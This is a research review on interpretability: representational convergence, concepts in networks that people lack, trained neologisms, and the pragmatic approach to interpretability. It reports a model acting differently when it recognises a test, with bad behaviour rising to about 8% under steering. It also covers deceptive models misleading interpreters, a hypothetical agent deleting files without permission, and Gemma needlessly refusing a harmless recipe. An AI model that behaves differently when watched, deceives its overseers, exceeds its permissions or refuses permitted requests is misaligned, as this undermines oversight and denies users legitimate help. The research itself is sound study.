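Any good predictor might also learn the same concepts because it models the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal reality. They found that vision models and language models measure the distances between items more similarly as the models get larger. If people's concepts also reflect reality, this would make a match between H and M more likely.

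The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity between models. One measure takes an item, such as a photo of a beagle and its caption, and lists its ten nearest neighbours in each model. If six items appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.6. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities between all items in each model.

CKA and neighbour overlap can both be too high by chance, especially for large models or when researchers report the best match among many pairs of layers. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to estimate the effect of chance, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains. After the correction, CKA largely stopped growing with model size, but neighbour overlap still grew. Larger models increasingly agree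 on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest view the *Aristotelian* hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the growth in CKA when researchers apply it to the highest score over all layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

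Similarity can also come from the design of the networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their average CKA was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training, so training made them less alike. The trained models were most similar in how they processed the input and on hard problems, where their reasoning tended to fail. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that agreement may partly reflect accidental correlations, unless the hypothesis also states what makes an activation represent one thing and not another.

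Some researchers are more confident. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says it extends to the human brain. But it also says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

Even complete agreement between models would not show that people share their concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could learn the same distinction while people have no concept for it. Ilyas and colleagues' classifiers come close to a real example, since networks with different designs learned similar patterns that people overlook. Convergence is good evidence that a distinction isn't a quirk of one model, but testing whether people share it requires comparing the models with people.

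### How to demonstrate such a concept

Pierucci and colleagues propose three requirements for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the representation reliably, changing it must change what the model does, and attempts to interpret it must give weak or unstable results while the representation itself stays stable. They write the second requirement as

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

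where Z is the candidate, Y is something measurable in the output, and "do" means that the researcher sets the value. If raising Z changes how often a model refuses requests, for example, the two probabilities differ. Equally large changes in random directions should not have the same effect, because otherwise the change may simply have disrupted the model. Researchers should also confirm the effect on data they didn't use to find the candidate.

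The third requirement needs the most work, because people fail to interpret features for many ordinary reasons. Some features may be noise, while others look obscure because they respond to the absence of something or because an SAE has split one concept between them. A serious attempt to explain a feature would therefore examine the inputs that suppress it and features from other training runs, and use methods such as verbalizers and the Jacobian lens. It would also give experts in the relevant subject time to study examples and propose descriptions that others can test on new cases.

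Schut and colleagues' use of student networks suggests a way to distinguish an unfamiliar concept from noise. Researchers could give the same examples to another network and to people, then test whether each can predict when the feature is active on new inputs. If neither could, the feature might have no pattern to learn. If the network succeeded and people kept failing, the distinction would be real but hard for people to learn. If people succeeded with practice but couldn't describe the distinction in existing words, it would have lacked a name, and they could invent one.

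None of these results would show that people can never understand a concept. People who fail after a week might succeed after a year, with better examples or with the help of a computer. A convincing case would need a reason why no amount of help could work, such as a proof that every correct explanation requires keeping more in mind at once than a person can. Even then, people might understand the concept in parts, as they do with long proofs.

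## New words, and understanding without translation

People often coin a word for something they keep needing to talk about, as they did with "doomscrolling". Hewitt and colleagues want researchers to coin words, which they call *neologisms*, for the distinctions found in networks. They treat interpretability as a two-way communication problem, because people need to refer to machine concepts and also to convey precise human concepts to machines.

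### The case for new words

Researchers limited to existing words can describe an unfamiliar concept in a paragraph each time they mention it, or they can use the nearest familiar word and risk forgetting that it doesn't quite fit. Hewitt and colleagues worry most about the second option, because people already tend to see human-like qualities in networks. They marked the sentiment neuron's concept with a subscript M to try to prevent this mistake.

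A successful word is also neither too narrow nor too broad. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to nearly everything and so conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues expect the pressures that shape ordinary words to give new words for machine concepts a useful level of detail too. But those pressures act on words that many people use for years, not on names that a team gives to thousands of features in an afternoon.

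One objection is that new words will become unnecessary because larger models' concepts will move closer to people's. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap, since people by definition don't know how to do what these machines do. This doesn't quite follow, because a chess program can beat people by applying familiar concepts to many more positions. Better support for their view is that grandmasters have learned concepts from AlphaZero.

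### Training a word

Hewitt and colleagues' method trains one new *embedding*, the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the first layer:

1. Add a token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word, such as "ensure".
2. Use the new token in otherwise ordinary prompts.
3. For each prompt, collect a "chosen" response that fits the intended meaning and a "rejected" one that doesn't.
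4. Adjust only the new embedding to make the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less so. Everything else in the model stays frozen.

Let *C* be the change in the logarithm of the chosen response's probability since training began, and *R* the same change for the rejected response. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(β(C − R)) − log σ(βC)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2. The first term shrinks as the chosen response gains on the rejected one. Used alone, it allowed both responses to become less likely as long as the rejected one fell further, and in early experiments the model's text deteriorated as a result. The second term discourages this. If *C* is −5 and *R* is −10, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the second rises from 0.69 to 1.31, so the total gets worse.

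Since the rest of the model is frozen, its behaviour is unchanged whenever a prompt leaves out the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. They used one new word in place of "ensure" in requests for responses of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma's responses to the test prompts never met these limits with "ensure", but many did with the new word.

Another word was meant to make repeated answers more varied. The researchers tested it by having Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, and within 40 tries over 99%. Without the new word, Gemma favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that even 100 tries would succeed only about 20% of the time. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

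Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. To learn a concept *from* the model, the researchers had Gemma write seven responses to each of 50 prompts and rate them from 1 to 5. They used the highest-rated response as the chosen one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one, so the resulting word stood for "good" according to Gemma's own ratings. Gemma rated responses meant to be "extremely good" in this sense 3.8 on average, and those meant to be "extremely not good" 3.2. It wrote effusively when asked for an extremely good tiramisu recipe, but refused to give an extremely not good one, as if the recipe might be dangerous. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest ratings.

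The training prompts had never put "not" before the new word, so the word seems to combine with ordinary grammar. But only Gemma learned the word. A person still has to compare the responses to find out what Gemma rates highly, and could have learned from the ratings themselves that it rates refusals low. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They suggest choosing concepts just beyond what people already understand, so that people can learn them with some help.

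### Asking a model what its new word means

A model may be able to provide some of that help. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven kinds of response in a newer model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word's meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the answers into a description. The training used only examples of each kind of response, never a definition, yet Gemma described responses matching the word for wrong answers as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

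Such descriptions could be pure invention, so the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is the share of the gap that the description closes between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

(result − usual) / (training − usual)

Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Gemma's responses normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average fell to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. An English word in a model's description can affect models in a way no English speaker would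 expect, which is a milder form of the problem with a verbalizer that swaps "king" and "cheese".

The table shows how much of the gap each wording closed. A score above 100% means the responses went further than the training examples.

| Kind of response | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
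| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, but a high score doesn't guarantee a correct definition. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to make spelling mistakes. Following it produces wrong answers very reliably, but it leaves out false statements written confidently in perfect English, so someone who relied on the description wouldn't expect them.

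Some of the synonyms also seem to reflect the embeddings from which training started. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

Earlier work on *continuous prompts*, trained lists of numbers that replace words in a prompt, gives another reason for caution. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes prompts that made a model classify sentiment well even though the nearest ordinary words described a different task or formed a piece of code. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had more success in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, where they drew descriptions from the model's internal representations as it ran. These descriptions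 were often accurate, and they were more faithful for prompts that worked better.

### Whether old words would do

If a long description works almost as well as a new word, the new word may be unnecessary. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested this more directly on a different model, Mistral 7B. They trained one word for answers of under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. For comparison, they gave the untrained model the plain instructions they had used to generate the training examples. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instructions 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the new word closed 69.2% and the instructions 85.7%.

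Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept. But they argue that people couldn't communicate well if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and that a short word can also form new combinations, such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". Park and colleagues' two words combined poorly. When a prompt used both, the answers were still fairly short, but the child-friendly word closed only 23.4% of its gap.

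Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had better results with words they trained together. One stood for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable. They compared these words with putting five examples in the prompt. For short answers alone, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the new word 74%. For answers that Gemini would rate as more probable, the new word succeeded 67% of the time and the examples 28%. When they asked for all three properties at once, the new words scored 0.48 on a combined measure and the examples 0.39.

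A new word therefore seems most useful where people can collect examples of a concept but can't easily describe it. The machine concept "more probable according to Gemini" is one example. But in these cases, being able to use the word also gives people the least understanding. Someone can use it to request probable answers, and usually get them, without being able to tell to which of two answers Gemini would assign a higher probability.

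### Letting the model teach

Another approach is to teach people new concepts. *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (2025) proposes using a model's representations to do this, either before an explanation or through a Socratic exchange. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model take the initiative by learning what its user knows over a long conversation and using this to help the user understand the model.

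They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge of chess. The model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The player could ask the model questions, which the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves couldn't do with AlphaZero. This example and their others are hypothetical.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a test of whether someone understands a concept or only uses its name. The person predicts whether the concept applies to each of a set of new inputs, such as new positions for a chess concept, and the researcher compares these predictions with the model's classifications. Nobody has yet shown by this test that they understand Gemma's "good".

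Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's cooperation. They recommend other methods for high-stakes uses, such as checking a model for hidden goals, because a deceptive model could mislead its student. In mid-2025, they saw a chance to learn from models while most still seemed cooperative. For less trustworthy models, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while changing its activations, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with evidence the researchers can see.

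Even a model trying to explain itself honestly may be unable to do so accurately. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who form correct sentences but often can't state the rules they follow. Barez and colleagues add that a model may invent a plausible explanation because its training rewarded fluent and helpful answers, and may contradict itself when someone rewords the question. They cite evidence that targeted training can make such reports more accurate, including reports of hidden objectives, though no self-report can show that a model has none. They recommend checking each report with an intervention: if a model reports that a fact influenced its answer, changing that fact inside the model should change the answer.

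### Working without a translation

Researchers can also work with a structure known only by its location and effects, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain what such evidence supports. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses requests, the intervention works under the conditions tested. That doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one. The two look and weigh the same, and you can only tell them apart by trying a magnet.

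Many practical tasks don't require a complete account of the mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a Google DeepMind team explained why it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a *proxy task*, a measurable version of the problem that it can study in today's models. It tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve a model's internals. Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a similar standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, judging interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible.

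The team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) contributed to this change. In 2024, it spent much of its time making SAE reconstructions more accurate, but couldn't tell how much a given improvement mattered. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody has thought to look for.

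Its main example of the new approach is an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In existing tests for harmful behaviour, the model showed none. It had become better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the model recognised a test. Google DeepMind's team describes this as using a model's internals without interpretability, because the purpose was control.

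Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, objects that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao compares such fixes to changing settings in broken software until the problem goes away. A reader replied that complete understanding is impossible, because a person would have to understand every detail of a model to rule out all the hidden structures that could invalidate an answer. Gao concedes that complete understanding may be impossible and that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. But the reply doesn't answer Gao's objection, because researchers can learn more about why a fix works without understanding the whole network.

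Google DeepMind's team sees a related danger in proxy tasks. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception entirely.

### Alarms without a name

For some uses, people don't need a name for what a monitor detects. Suppose an unnamed direction is active in 90% of conversations in which a model goes on to delete files without permission, and in 1% of others. A company could prevent most of the deletions by pausing the model whenever the direction becomes active.

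But if only 100 of every 100,000 conversations lead to such a deletion, the direction will be active in 90 of those and in 999 harmless ones, so about 11 of every 12 alarms will be false. If reviewers knew that the direction represented, say, "the user seems to have abandoned this project", they could check whether the user had. Without a name, they know only that something may be wrong, and they can't predict which new situations will trigger the alarm or recognise a bad reason for it. A doctor could spot the flaw in the pneumonia model that Lipton described because the model's rule was about asthma, but the same rule attached to an unnamed direction would have looked like an accurate predictor.

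A name can also be necessary to interpret the result of an intervention. The 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an estimate of how the model would behave outside a test only if the vector contained awareness of being tested and little else. According to a footnote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, such a vector might also contain concepts related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it might have caused the bad behaviour researchers observed. The team doesn't think this happened, but recommends checking for it. One check would be to subtract the vector in situations so realistic that the model doesn't suspect a test. If bad behaviour increased there too, subtracting the vector must do more than remove suspicion.
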